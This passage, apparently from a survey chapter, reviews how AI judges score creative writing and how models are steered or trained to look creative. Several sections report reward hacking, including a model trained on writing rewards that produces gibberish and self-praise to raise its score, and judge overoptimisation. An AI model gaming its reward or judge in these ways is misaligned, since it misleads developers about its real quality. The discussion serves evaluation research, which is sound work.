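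The two explanations are compatible, since a model might recognise its own text by how predictable it is. A researcher could try to separate them by comparing a judge's scores for its own stories with its scores for other authors' stories of the same perplexity. If the judge no longer favoured its own stories, familiarity would be enough to explain the original preference.

Neither study used fiction, where a preference for predictable text would matter most. An original story tends to contain unexpected words and events, which raise its perplexity. A judge that favoured low perplexity would therefore mark down some of the qualities that a creativity score is supposed to reward.

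A preference for familiar text doesn't easily explain Heilig's results. A phrase about a corpus bleeding through a cryptographic hash is presumably very improbable, so a judge that favored only predictable text should have given it a low score. But a model may associate individual words such as "void" and "eschaton" with serious literature, even if it would rarely put them in the same sentence. If so, the preference for literary vocabulary is a separate bias, and a judge could have both.

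A third explanation is that a model writes and judges by the same standards. If training has led it to favor prose with a metaphor in every line, it will write such prose and rate it highly. A second model with similar training would do the same, so apparent self-preference could be a preference that many models share. Heilig told AFP that such preferences could pass from one version to the next when companies use models to judge each other's work during development.

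### Changing only the stated author

Researchers measure how much a stated author affects a judge by keeping the texts the same and changing the labels. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested both people and language models this way. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book by French writer Raymond Queneau that tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. In the story, a man argues with another passenger on a bus and later gets advice about his clothes.

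The researchers chose 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney. For each one, they gave GPT-4 a plain version of the story and a short instruction to rewrite it in the same style. Then 556 people and 13 language models compared GPT-4's version with Wright's and picked the one that better matched the style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct names and a third saw the names swapped. Each person judged five pairs. The table shows how often they picked GPT-4's version.

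| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define the label effect as the difference between the last two rows, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. Compared with the true labels, swapped labels multiplied the odds of picking GPT-4's version by 1.75 for people and 4.21 for the models. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. The effect was smallest for Llama 4 Maverick and largest for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

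The true labels named a celebrated author and a chatbot, so Queneau's reputation could have caused some of the effect. The researchers therefore also tested the models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and then with an "award-winning AI" and an unnamed human. The effect was about the same size both times. They didn't repeat these checks with people, and some participants may have skimmed past the labels, which would make the human effect look smaller. The models clearly react to labels, but the 2.5-fold difference between models and people is less certain.

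The exercise that forbids the letter "e" is the clearest example, because anyone can check the rule. Wright's translation follows it, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models picked GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs with the true labels and 63.9% with the labels swapped. GPT-4o mini praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter. People picked that version less often when it carried the human label, 18.2% of the time compared with 38.7% under the true label. But each group had only about 30 people, so the drop could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the human label didn't persuade people to overlook the mistakes.

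People were sometimes easier to influence than the models. In the exercise with a "feminine" narrator, swapping the labels raised the rate of choosing GPT-4's version by 20.8 points among people and 7.7 points among the models. The models nearly always preferred Wright's version of that exercise, which suggests that labels have less effect when one text is a much better match.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used pairs of stories from LitBench, the dataset based on Reddit votes. People had written all the stories, so differences between human and machine prose could not affect the results. The researchers told each judge model that a human had written one story and a language model the other, then swapped the labels. Across 100 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first story 78 times when it had the human label and 62 times when it had the machine label. Gemini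 2.5 Flash chose it 83 and 61 times, respectively.

The researchers call these 16- and 22-point differences "verdict shift rates", but they are net changes. If some verdicts moved towards the machine label and more moved away from it, the total number that changed would be larger. The effect was smaller for answers to factual questions, at 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Gemini. With 100 pairs, differences that small could be due to chance.

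The date on a story also affected the judges' choices. GPT-4o was 16 points more likely to choose a story labelled as written in 2025 than the same story labelled 1950, while for Gemini the difference was only 4 points. The judges seem to use several kinds of background information that should not affect their choice.

In 2026, other researchers collected 3,600 questionnaire responses from language models about identical stories labelled with different authors. The models rated a story more favourably when the label named a human author, or a human working with AI, than when it named AI alone. The researchers ran each combination of story, label and model 100 times, so the results are precise for each combination but provide less evidence about other stories. The higher ratings for joint authorship suggest that the models penalise the absence of a human author more than any use of AI.

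### Reasons that change with the label

A researcher can't detect the label effect by asking the judge for an explanation. In Marioriyad and colleagues' study, no explanation mentioned a label. The judges gave reasons such as clarity and fluency, even when only the label had changed.

Haverals and Martin compared the explanations that judges gave with the true labels and with the labels swapped. In 1,204 pairs of explanations, the judge discussed both times how well the texts followed the rules of the style. In 30.1% of these pairs, the argument favoured one text with the true labels and the other with the labels swapped. For example, the models called Wright's Cockney spelling a deep commitment to the accent when they had the true labels, but "nearly incomprehensible" or a caricature when it was labelled as AI-written.

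Arguments about novelty changed sides in 13.1% of pairs, and arguments about clarity in 9.0%. The researchers suggest that Queneau's versions are so unconventional, and sometimes so hard to read, that a label can do little to hide these qualities. Creativity scores might therefore be less sensitive to labels than authenticity or style scores. This is a guess, because the judges were choosing the better match for a style, and the percentages describe their explanations, not their scores.

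### Why the results seem to conflict

Tutone and colleagues' judge preferred machine stories when authorship was hidden, while the labelling studies found that judges give writing lower scores when it is labelled as machine-written. These results are compatible because the preference in the first case was a response to the text alone, without any label.

Haverals and Martin's second experiment shows both effects. They had 14 models write all 30 exercises and then judge each other's versions against Queneau's, for a total of 17,596 verdicts. The models chose the machine version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The judges had a small preference for the machine text and a larger one for whichever text was labeled human. These preferences conflicted when the labels were true, but both favored the machine text when the labels were swapped.

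People can show the same pattern. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* ("People like AI stories better") describes experiments in which about 2,500 adults rated short stories by professional authors and by ChatGPT. Nearly all groups rated ChatGPT's stories higher, and even people who knew a lot about literature were not good at telling them apart. According to Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same research, the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories when they were labelled as written by a person.

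The researchers think readers liked ChatGPT's stories because they were clearer and less complex. But the study used only six stories, and ChatGPT's three were new versions of the three human ones. Because ChatGPT started with plots that professional authors had invented, the experiment compared how the stories were told more than how original they were.

The direction of a judge model's bias therefore depends on where people use the model. It is more likely to overrate machine writing in a benchmark that hides the authors, and more likely to underrate it at a magazine that asks authors to declare their use of AI and passes the declaration on to the judge.

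### Reducing the biases

Hiding the author's name easily removes the label effect. The researcher also has to delete any phrases that give the author away, as Haverals and Martin did with lines such as "Here is the rewritten version:". A judge might still identify the author of a famous text, such as Queneau's exercises, from its training data. Hiding the name also doesn't remove the judge's reaction to the prose. Adding a machine label to offset that reaction would be a poor fix, because the two effects vary from model to model and would seldom cancel out exactly.

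Using several judges from different developers reduces self-preference. Suppose three judges each add 0.3 points to any machine-written story and another 0.6 to their own. A story by one of them gets an average bonus of 0.5 from the panel, compared with 0.9 from its author alone. Leaving out the judge that wrote the story lowers the bonus to 0.3, but adding more judges with the same preference for machine-written stories can't lower it further. The label effect is a real example of a shared preference, since all 13 of Haverals and Martin's models had it.

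Order swapping deals with position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a text because it comes first or second. The researcher has the judge compare each pair twice, with the stories in opposite orders, and counts a tie if the judge chooses a different story the second time. In all 16 labelled conditions that Marioriyad and colleagues ran with LitBench stories, the judge chose the first story more than half the time. GPT-4o chose it 70% of the time and Gemini 72%, averaged over both arrangements of the human and machine labels. Unless the better stories happened to come first, position affected the judges' choices at least as much as the labels did. But order swapping doesn't correct a preference for certain words or a certain author, because the words and the label move with the story.

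Calibration on human ratings can correct preferences that all the judges share. People rate a sample of human and machine stories without knowing who wrote them, and the researcher adjusts the judge's scores to match. In Tutone and colleagues' data, the machine stories' lead on novelty was 0.55 points larger in the judge's scores than in people's, so the researcher would subtract 0.55 from the machine stories' novelty scores. This corrects the average but leaves the ranking within each group unchanged. Calibration can't help when the judge gives every story full marks, as it did for the machine stories' creativity, because no adjustment can recover differences that are missing from the scores.

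The correction also applies only to the judge, the writing models and the readers used to calculate it. A new writing model with a different style would require a new sample. Calibrating on casual readers could preserve a preference for clear, simple stories, since those readers may like ChatGPT's prose for the same qualities that earn it high scores from the judge.

An easier way to check whether a judge rewards nonsense is to mix a few meaningless passages in literary language into the stories it scores. A judge that scores them above competent, plain writing is unsuitable for the task, however well it agrees with other judges. Each test would need new passages, since a model may learn to recognise published ones.

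## Raising test scores by steering and training

A researcher could try to make a model more creative by raising its score on a creativity test, but the model may improve only at the test. On the DAT, a simple greedy program outscored language models by a wide margin, and Nakajima and colleagues found that no model beat lists of random nouns.

The DAT's correlation with writing quality doesn't remove this danger. Schapiro and colleagues found that models with higher DAT scores tended to write better stories, but nobody had adjusted those models to do well on the DAT. Adjusting a model to raise its DAT score may leave its stories unchanged.

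### Four checks

Four kinds of evidence help to separate a more creative model from one that has learnt the test:

- The model improves on held-out tasks, which the researchers used neither for training nor for choosing settings. A better story after training on word lists is stronger evidence than a better word list.
- People who don't know which model wrote an answer rate the new answers higher. If the same automatic measure is both the training target and the final test, it will usually rise whether or not the answers are better.
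- The model's answers vary at least as much from run to run as before. A model that had memorised one excellent list would fail this check.
- Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stay about the same. A fall means that the creativity gain has a cost, and a rise suggests that the model may simply have become more capable.

Creativity training for people raises similar doubts. In *The impact of creativity training on creative performance*, Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) analysed 169 studies from five decades. They note that earlier reviews had neglected study quality and publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour successful results.

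### Prompts and sampling settings

The lightest intervention is to change the prompt. *CreativityPrism* reports the AUT scores of five small models under several prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. OLMo2-13B scored .34 with a plain prompt, .39 when the prompt asked for creative uses and .65 with the best of the prompts designed to improve its answers. The other four models also gained far more from these prompts than from a simple request for creativity.

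Prompting does not change a model's weights, so these gains come from abilities the models already had. Anyone who claims that training has made a model more creative should therefore compare it with the original model under a good prompt, because the training may have done only what a better prompt would do.

Raising the temperature doesn't change the weights either, and its effect on DAT scores has differed between studies.

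### How CreativityNeuro changes a model

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed the weights directly, without any training. Each weight is a number that multiplies a signal passing through the model. The method looks for weights that matter more for creative requests than for ordinary ones, and amplifies them:

1. The researchers write ten creative prompts and ten ordinary ones. One set contrasts "Surprise me" with "Be precise". Another contrasts requests for unusual and standard opening lines.
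2. They run the prompts through the model and calculate each weight's importance as S_ij = Σ |W_ij| × ‖x_j‖. Here W_ij is the weight, ‖x_j‖ is the strength of the signal it receives, and the sum covers every token in the prompts. A weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of 4 adds 2 to its total, while a weight of −2 that receives a signal of 0.1 adds only 0.2.
3. In each layer of the model, they select the most important weights for the creative prompts, for example the top 10%. They then drop any that are also in the top 10% for the ordinary prompts.
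4. They multiply the remaining weights by 1 + α. If α is 0.5, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.75.

In step 2, the model reads the prompts but doesn't write answers, so the method finds weights that respond to requests for creativity. These may differ from the weights that produce creative answers.

The researchers steered six models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. DAT scores rose in all six, by up to 14 percentile points when ranked against human scores. The steered models averaged the 94.1st percentile, while the original models with creative example prompts averaged the 87.9th. If human scores follow a bell curve, that gap is less than three points on the DAT's own scale.

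Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers tried at least 96 combinations of prompt set, α and share of weights for each model and kept the one with the best DAT results. However, prompt sets that never mentioned word lists also raised scores significantly, so the method wasn't just picking out weights tied to the DAT's instructions.

The researchers did not compare their method with amplifying the same number of randomly chosen weights. This matters because any change that makes a model choose nouns more randomly could raise its DAT score.

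### What the reviewers thought

The human ratings are better evidence because the researchers chose the settings by DAT score and then tested them on two other tasks, the AUT and the Task Task. In the Task Task, the model invents a game-show challenge, such as building a periscope from household objects to see round a bookcase.

The study had 720 reviewers, half of whom rated a rival method. For each model and task, 30 people rated five CreativityNeuro answers and five from the original model, without knowing which were which. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

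| Task | Quality | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| AUT | Originality | +.36 |
| AUT | Surprise | +.43 |
| Task Task | Originality | +.40 |
| Task Task | Creativity | +.24 |

An effect of .36 is modest. If ratings are normally distributed, a random answer from the steered model would be rated higher than a random answer from the original about 60% of the time. The gain in AUT originality was statistically significant in four of the six models, and the gain in surprise was significant in five.

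The other method, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals as it writes, without changing the weights. The researchers calculated the pattern from the difference between a model's best and worst DAT lists. Activation steering reached the 93.9th percentile on the DAT, almost the same as CreativityNeuro. But it did not reliably improve people's ratings on the other two tasks, so the DAT score alone could not have shown which method would transfer to other tasks.

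The AUT partly overlapped with CreativityNeuro's prompt sets. One set includes a request for unusual uses for a brick, which was also one of the AUT objects. The originality gain on the Task Task, which had no such overlap, was about as large as on the AUT.

Length could account for some of the ratings. One of the top-rated steered answers explains in 33 words how to turn a book into a giant marimba, while the original model's answer printed beside it suggests a planter in 18 words. One pair isn't enough to show that steered answers were generally longer, and the paper doesn't compare their lengths.

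People also rated the steered AUT answers as less useful. The researchers regard this as the usual trade-off, since originality and usefulness already had a correlation of −.49 in the original models' answers. Steering improved the combination of originality, surprise and usefulness by 15.2%, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = .18). CreativityNeuro may therefore have traded usefulness for originality, which would not be an overall gain if a creative idea has to be both original and effective.

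### Variety and general ability after steering

Steering did make the models' word choices more varied. The original models' ten most common words made up 25.5% of their DAT answers, and steering cut that share by 10.2 percentage points. Before steering, three words (galaxy, quasar and xylophone) were among the 30 most common in all three model families.

The improvement was much smaller on longer answers. CreativityNeuro reduced the average similarity between a model's own answers by 2.4% on the AUT and 5.5% on the Task Task. Activation steering reduced it more on the AUT, by 6.6%, but people didn't find its answers reliably more original, so variety and originality can evidently change separately.

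General ability fell, with accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, dropping by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The researchers tried to prevent this by also excluding weights that were important for MMLU questions. DAT scores rose slightly further, but MMLU accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning use the same weights, though they acknowledge that their way of measuring importance could explain the result.

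The results on held-out tasks, human ratings and variety thus support CreativityNeuro, but it fails the check on general ability. Because it reduces accuracy and usefulness, it is better suited to brainstorming than to use as a general assistant.

### Training on human creativity ratings

Training can change a model far more thoroughly than amplifying some of its weights can. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) started with more than 200,000 answers to creativity tasks, written and rated by people. From these they built 42,058 pairs of English answers. The two answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, and one was rated more creative than the other.

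They used direct preference optimisation on these pairs, but changed how much each one counts:

loss = (λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality) × ordinary loss.

The four scores describe the preferred answer, and the λs set how much each one counts. Diversity is the answer's average semantic distance from other preferred answers to the prompt, and surprise is its perplexity under another language model. If only novelty counts, a pair whose preferred answer scores .8 for novelty affects training four times as much as one whose preferred answer scores .2.

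The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested them on new prompts and on two tasks not used in training, poems and sentence completion. Each version generally did best on the quality it was trained for. This is weak evidence of creativity, because the measures of novelty, diversity and surprise were the same ones used in training.

NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark, is a fairer test of variety. It counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives in ten attempts. The trained models set a new record for novelty, but their quality scores were slightly below those of a simpler version trained only to imitate highly rated human answers.

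Human raters confirmed some of the gains. The fifteen raters compared sentence endings 320 times and were told to ignore length. They preferred the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to every baseline, including GPT-4o. A version also trained for quality did slightly less well.

The comparison covered only one task and four prompts, and the raters' agreement was moderate (.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers also preselected each model's four best answers per prompt, using an automated score that included the qualities they had trained for. The result therefore shows that people liked these models' best answers, but provides little evidence about their typical ones.

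The researchers noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about a sleepover, GPT-4o described a fort of pillows and fairy lights, while the version trained for surprise had the guests operate on each other to implant an adrenaline gland. One possible cause is that the training collection included tests of malevolent creativity. The researchers evaluated the models on held-out tasks, people's ratings and variety, but did not report tests of general knowledge or reasoning, so the evidence doesn't show whether the models kept their other abilities.

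### Learning from a word game

*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with rewards from a simplified version of Codenames, a word-association game. The training used no creativity ratings.

The board has two groups of words, targets and non-targets. One player sees the groups and gives a one-word clue. The other sees only the mixed words and guesses which ones the clue refers to. For example, "platform" could link chair, altar and stage. The model practised both roles. When it gave the clue, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the guessing. The reward was

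reward = targets guessed / all targets − non-targets guessed / all non-targets − guesses not on the board / all guesses.

With four targets and four non-targets, the reward is .75 − .25 − 0 = .5 if the guesser picks three targets and one non-target, and 1 if the round is perfect.

This reward is hard to dispute, but it doesn't require originality. "Ocean" is an excellent clue for tide, wave and salt because everyone makes the connection. An unusual clue gets a higher reward only if it helps the guesser find more targets or avoid more mistakes. The game therefore trains a model to find links that others can follow, which is closer to the Remote Associates Test than to the AUT.

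The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,680 examples. Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge model in the final tests. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Test | Scored by | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT, creativity | Judge model | 2.50 → 2.50 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 3.37 → 3.35 |
| DAT, semantic distance | Embeddings | .552 → .542 | .538 → .528 | .584 → .589 |
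| DAT, different words in 100 lists | Count | 201 → 101 | 158 → 106 | 259 → 283 |
| Remote Associates Test | Answer key | 5.5% → 5.9% | 11.4% → 12.5% | 34.3% → 35.1% |
| Five-sentence stories, creativity | Judge model | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| EQ-Bench stories | Judge model | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |

The gains were small even on tasks that resemble the game. The Remote Associates percentages are consistent with a 271-item test, which would mean the three models got one, three and two more items right. On the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, where players sort 16 words into four groups, the 8B model's share of perfect solutions fell from 50.8% to 47.2%. The researchers found that the trained model reasoned for longer and broke the puzzle's rules more often. With reasoning switched off, the model did equally well before and after training.

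Transfer to more distant tasks was no clearer. AUT creativity barely changed, and a judge model rated the 8B model's stories at most 0.19 points higher. The two smaller models lost a third or more of their DAT vocabulary.

Deshpande and colleagues stress that the 8B model improved on 20 of 23 measures across ten benchmarks, which also covered humour and metaphor. So many small gains would be unlikely by chance if the measures were independent, but several come from the same benchmark and so may be correlated. The results table has no margins of error, and no human ratings confirm the creativity gains.

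General ability changed too. On one 30-problem mathematics contest, the 1.7B model went from 13 correct answers to 17, while the 8B model went from 24 to 20. The researchers suggest that small models gain precision and larger ones gain creativity, but this is only a hypothesis because they tested three models and the changes were small. They also did not train a comparison model on a different game or puzzle, so they can't tell whether word association caused any of the changes.

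### Rewarding the test's own qualities

A more obvious approach is to train models directly on a creativity test. Fukuda, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Japanese Creativity Benchmarks and Applying them to Enhance LLM Creativity*, tested whether training on the DAT made models more creative. According to Deshpande and colleagues, it helped only under specific conditions.

*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models with a reward that combined judge models' scores for novelty, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. Three trained models improved by 9.8% to 13.4% on stories and by 8.7% to 10.2% on charts, as scored by automatic evaluators. The reward correlated at .78 with people's creativity ratings on a sample of stories, which supports it as a measure, but people did not compare the models' stories from before and after training.

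The programming results don't depend on a judge's taste, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Two models improved by about 6% to 8%, and the third got slightly worse. The gains are real transfer to a distant task, but they could come from better reasoning or closer attention to instructions. The researchers did not report how much answers varied from run to run. They acknowledge that using language models for both training and evaluation could be circular.

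A model can also easily achieve novelty by writing nonsense. *PPO-HSC* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for novelty may produce gibberish, and combines the novelty reward with a check that the text remains plausible. *ExTra* (2026), which concerns problems with right and wrong answers, gives a novelty bonus only to correct solutions. Both designs account for something like effectiveness, the other half of the definition of creativity.

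The training algorithm can also undermine the reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that depend on the whole group of answers. As the researchers increased a weight in the reward, ordinary GRPO made the answers more alike, while a modified version made them more diverse.

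## Training language models on a judge's writing scores

A developer who wants a model to write better stories can train it to earn higher scores from a judge model. The reward then depends on finished stories instead of a word game or a list of nouns. But judge models can also give higher scores to longer text, ornate vocabulary and writing that resembles their own, so training can push the model towards any of these.

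### The training loop

Most of the experiments in this section use GRPO, the method that compares a model's answers within a group. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes several stories for the same prompt, typically between 8 and 16.
2. The judge scores each story.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
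4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the word choices in above-average stories become more likely, and those in below-average stories less likely.
5. The adjusted model starts the next round with new prompts.

Suppose four stories score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the adjusted scores are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the model more likely to write like the fourth story and less likely to write like the first. The score doesn't indicate why the fourth story did better, so if that story had both the best plot and the most metaphors, training encourages both.

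The program usually also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then maximises

average judge score − β × drift.

Drift is the average of log(p_new / p_start) over the stories that the trained model writes, where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to a story. If the trained model is typically 20 times as likely as the starting model to write its stories, the drift is log 20, or about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 points. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, but it limits good changes as much as bad ones.

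### Picking the best of n stories

A developer can also use a judge without training the model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n stories, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The judge can choose only among stories the model can already write, and the developer pays to generate n stories for every request. Training costs more at the start, but afterwards the model writes only one story per request.

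Both methods pass on the judge's errors. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a story's quality and a style feature, such as how ornate the vocabulary is. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 16 stories is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points, above the mean. Quality and style each contribute about 1.25 of those points.

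Half of the selection was based on style. A judge that scored only quality would have picked a story 1.77 points better than average from the same 16. The flawed judge does about as well as a perfect judge choosing from six stories.

If quality and style have standard deviations of σ_q and σ_s in the judge's score, the average gain in quality is

1.77 × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_s²).

When style varies twice as much as quality, quality rises by only 0.79 points and style by 3.2. A style feature therefore limits the gain in quality more if the judge gives it more weight, or if the stories differ more in how much of it they have.

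### When quality starts to fall

In this example, quality rises more slowly than it should but never falls, because style doesn't lower it. Suppose instead that each point of style above 1 lowers quality by half a point, as it might if readers tire of ornate prose. Raising a story's style from 1 to 5 then lowers its quality by 2 points but still raises the judge's score by 2 points.

Best-of-16 selection would hardly ever find a story with a style score of 5, because the starting model almost never writes one. Training can reach that score in small steps, since each round starts with the model the last round produced.

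Overoptimisation means raising a proxy reward past the point where quality still improves. Gao and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 by training against one reward model and using another, the "gold" model, to represent true quality. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising the first model's score beyond a certain point lowered the gold model's score. The experiment was not about creative writing, and its measure of true quality was itself a model.

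*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why a score can stop tracking quality during training. Early on, higher scores usually go with better answers. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards text unlike the examples the reward model learnt from, and the reward model's scores are less reliable for such text. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score this way without doing the task better.

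A judge's accuracy on existing stories doesn't show how well the judge will work as a training reward. The LitBench judge's 78% accuracy, for example, was measured on stories by people who were not writing to please that judge.

### A high score for gibberish

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Chinese writing tasks with two different rewards. They work for Alibaba, so the paper is also a developer's account of how it rewards writing.

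One reward came from a conventional reward model, which gives each text a single score. It was trained on about 200,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, 30,000 of them about writing. The other came from a pairwise judge, which writes its own criteria for the task, criticises two texts and scores both from 0 to 10. In each group, the training program picked one text at random as a reference. Texts that beat it got a reward of 1, and the rest got −1.

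Training with the conventional reward raised Qwen3-32B's score on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, from 6.89 to 8.87, the highest of any model in the paper. However, the researchers had noticed early on that the model's responses were becoming largely unreadable. When trained with the pairwise judge instead, the model scored 8.29.

A separate reward model that the researchers had trained for evaluation ranked the two in the opposite order. It gave 2.83 to the model trained with the conventional reward and 3.84 to the one trained with the pairwise judge. Even this evaluator was not fully reliable, since it scored the model that produced gibberish well above the untrained model (1.23).

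Training with the conventional reward also produced responses 45% longer than training with the pairwise judge. The model's explanation or praise of its own work made up about 22% of their length, compared with about 4% for the pairwise judge. Adding a paragraph on how well a story meets the request is an easy way to raise the story's score without improving it.

Surprisingly, the conventional reward model was more accurate than the pairwise judge on existing texts. It matched the recorded preferences on 64.7% of pairs of cultural and creative writing, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. The less accurate judge may have been harder to exploit. The researchers also used a different training algorithm with each reward, so the judge may not explain the whole difference in training results.

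The human evaluation tested a different model, Writing-R1, which had already learnt to follow instructions before training with the pairwise judge. On 166 prompts, people preferred it to its starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and called the rest ties. Against a version trained with the conventional reward, it won 28 times and lost 18. The improvement over the starting model is convincing, but the lead over the conventionally trained version could easily be due to chance.

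### Writing quality and instructions

Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) found a similar problem with length in *RLMR*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reward model based on 200,000 human choices between responses. The tasks ranged from fiction to advertising slogans and letters. As the reward rose, the average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens, and the model's accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well models follow checkable instructions such as word limits, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%.

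One solution has been to use a second model to check whether a response meets every requirement. If it doesn't, the training program deducts enough points to put the response below the group's average. Suppose three responses score 7, 8 and 4, and the one with 8 exceeds the word limit. Deducting 4 points from it gives scores of 7, 4 and 4, with an average of 5. Only the first response is now above average, so training encourages only that one.

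With this rule, IFEval accuracy rose to 86.7%. The WritingBench score rose from 6.14 for the original model to 7.93, while the model trained on the writing reward alone scored 7.05. In a human evaluation of 200 prompts, the new model beat the writing-only model in 45.5% of comparisons. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which would fit if all the other comparisons were ties and each tie counted as half a win.

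People in the evaluation preferred one way of training to another, but that doesn't show that the writing-only reward made the prose worse than the original model's. The clearest damage was to instruction following, which that reward didn't measure separately.

### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest human preference for stories from models trained this way. Its judge learnt from more than 4,000 pairs of stories compared by professional screenwriters, and from pairs where several language models agreed on the better story. The judge writes an analysis of both stories before choosing one. On 500 new pairs, it agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size.

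The researchers used this judge to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. People then compared its continuations with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before judge-based training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard training with a conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
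| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In another comparison, the researchers changed only the judge. People preferred the model trained with the new judge 62.7% of the time. Unlike in Jia and colleagues' experiment, the more accurate judge produced the better model. Accuracy probably helps, but a judge also has to remain accurate on the unusual texts that training produces.

Motwani and colleagues' rubric-trained model also did nearly as well with people as with its judge. These results are good for judge-based training because readers confirmed them, but people liking the stories better doesn't necessarily mean the stories were more original. Win rates also compare one story with another, so a model could win most comparisons while giving every user nearly the same plot.

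### Rewarding different stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, tried to prevent this sameness with a reward for differences between stories. In their method, DivLM, they first trained Llama 3.1 8B on fiction and then used GRPO to train it on groups of ten stories per prompt.

A judge model checks whether each story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary about itself. A story that passes all three checks scores 1 for quality, and one that passes two scores 2/3. Badly flawed stories, such as incoherent ones, score −1. Only stories that score at least 2/3 can earn a diversity bonus, so the model being trained can't earn it by writing varied but incoherent stories.

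The bonus is the average of four scores between 0 and 1. Three of them reward an even spread of genres, tones and styles across the group. The fourth rewards names that other stories don't use:

name score = (1 − average of (g − 1) / (G − 1))^5,

where G is the number of stories in the group, g is the number that contain a given name, and the average covers all the names in the story. If a story's only named character also appears in three of the other nine stories, g is 4 and the score is (1 − 3/9)^5, or about .13. A name that appears nowhere else scores 1.

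The table compares DivLM with the original model, a version rewarded for semantic distance instead of the four scores, and DDPO, an earlier method for training models to write varied text. "Genres" and "styles" are the average shares of the nine genres and three styles that appeared in a group. Semantic distance is on a scale half the usual size.

| Version | Complete stories | Genres | Styles | Semantic distance |
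|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 21.0% | 54.2% | .125 |
| DDPO | 1.7% | 34.1% | 65.7% | .236 |
| Distance reward | 85.0% | 31.9% | 53.9% | .230 |
| DivLM | 98.5% | 38.2% | 80.1% | .226 |

Ten stories by DivLM covered more than three genres on average, compared with about two for the original model. The distance reward raised semantic distance slightly more than DivLM did but left the range of styles unchanged. Human stories for the same prompts had an average distance of .297, so DivLM closed more than half the gap.

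The genre and style results were likely to improve because they come from the kind of judgements that DivLM's reward used. The human ratings are more independent. Three people rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. DivLM averaged 3.87 for diversity and 4.02 for quality, while DDPO averaged 2.95 and 1.79. DDPO had the highest semantic distance in the table, but readers did not find its mostly unfinished stories especially varied. The researchers trained the DDPO version themselves, and better settings might have improved it.

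People did not rate the original model, so we don't know how much readers would think DivLM improved on it. A dull but complete story passes the quality checks, and the reward doesn't discourage repeated phrases other than names. The researchers say they studied diversity, not creativity as a whole.

### Planting a weakness in the judge

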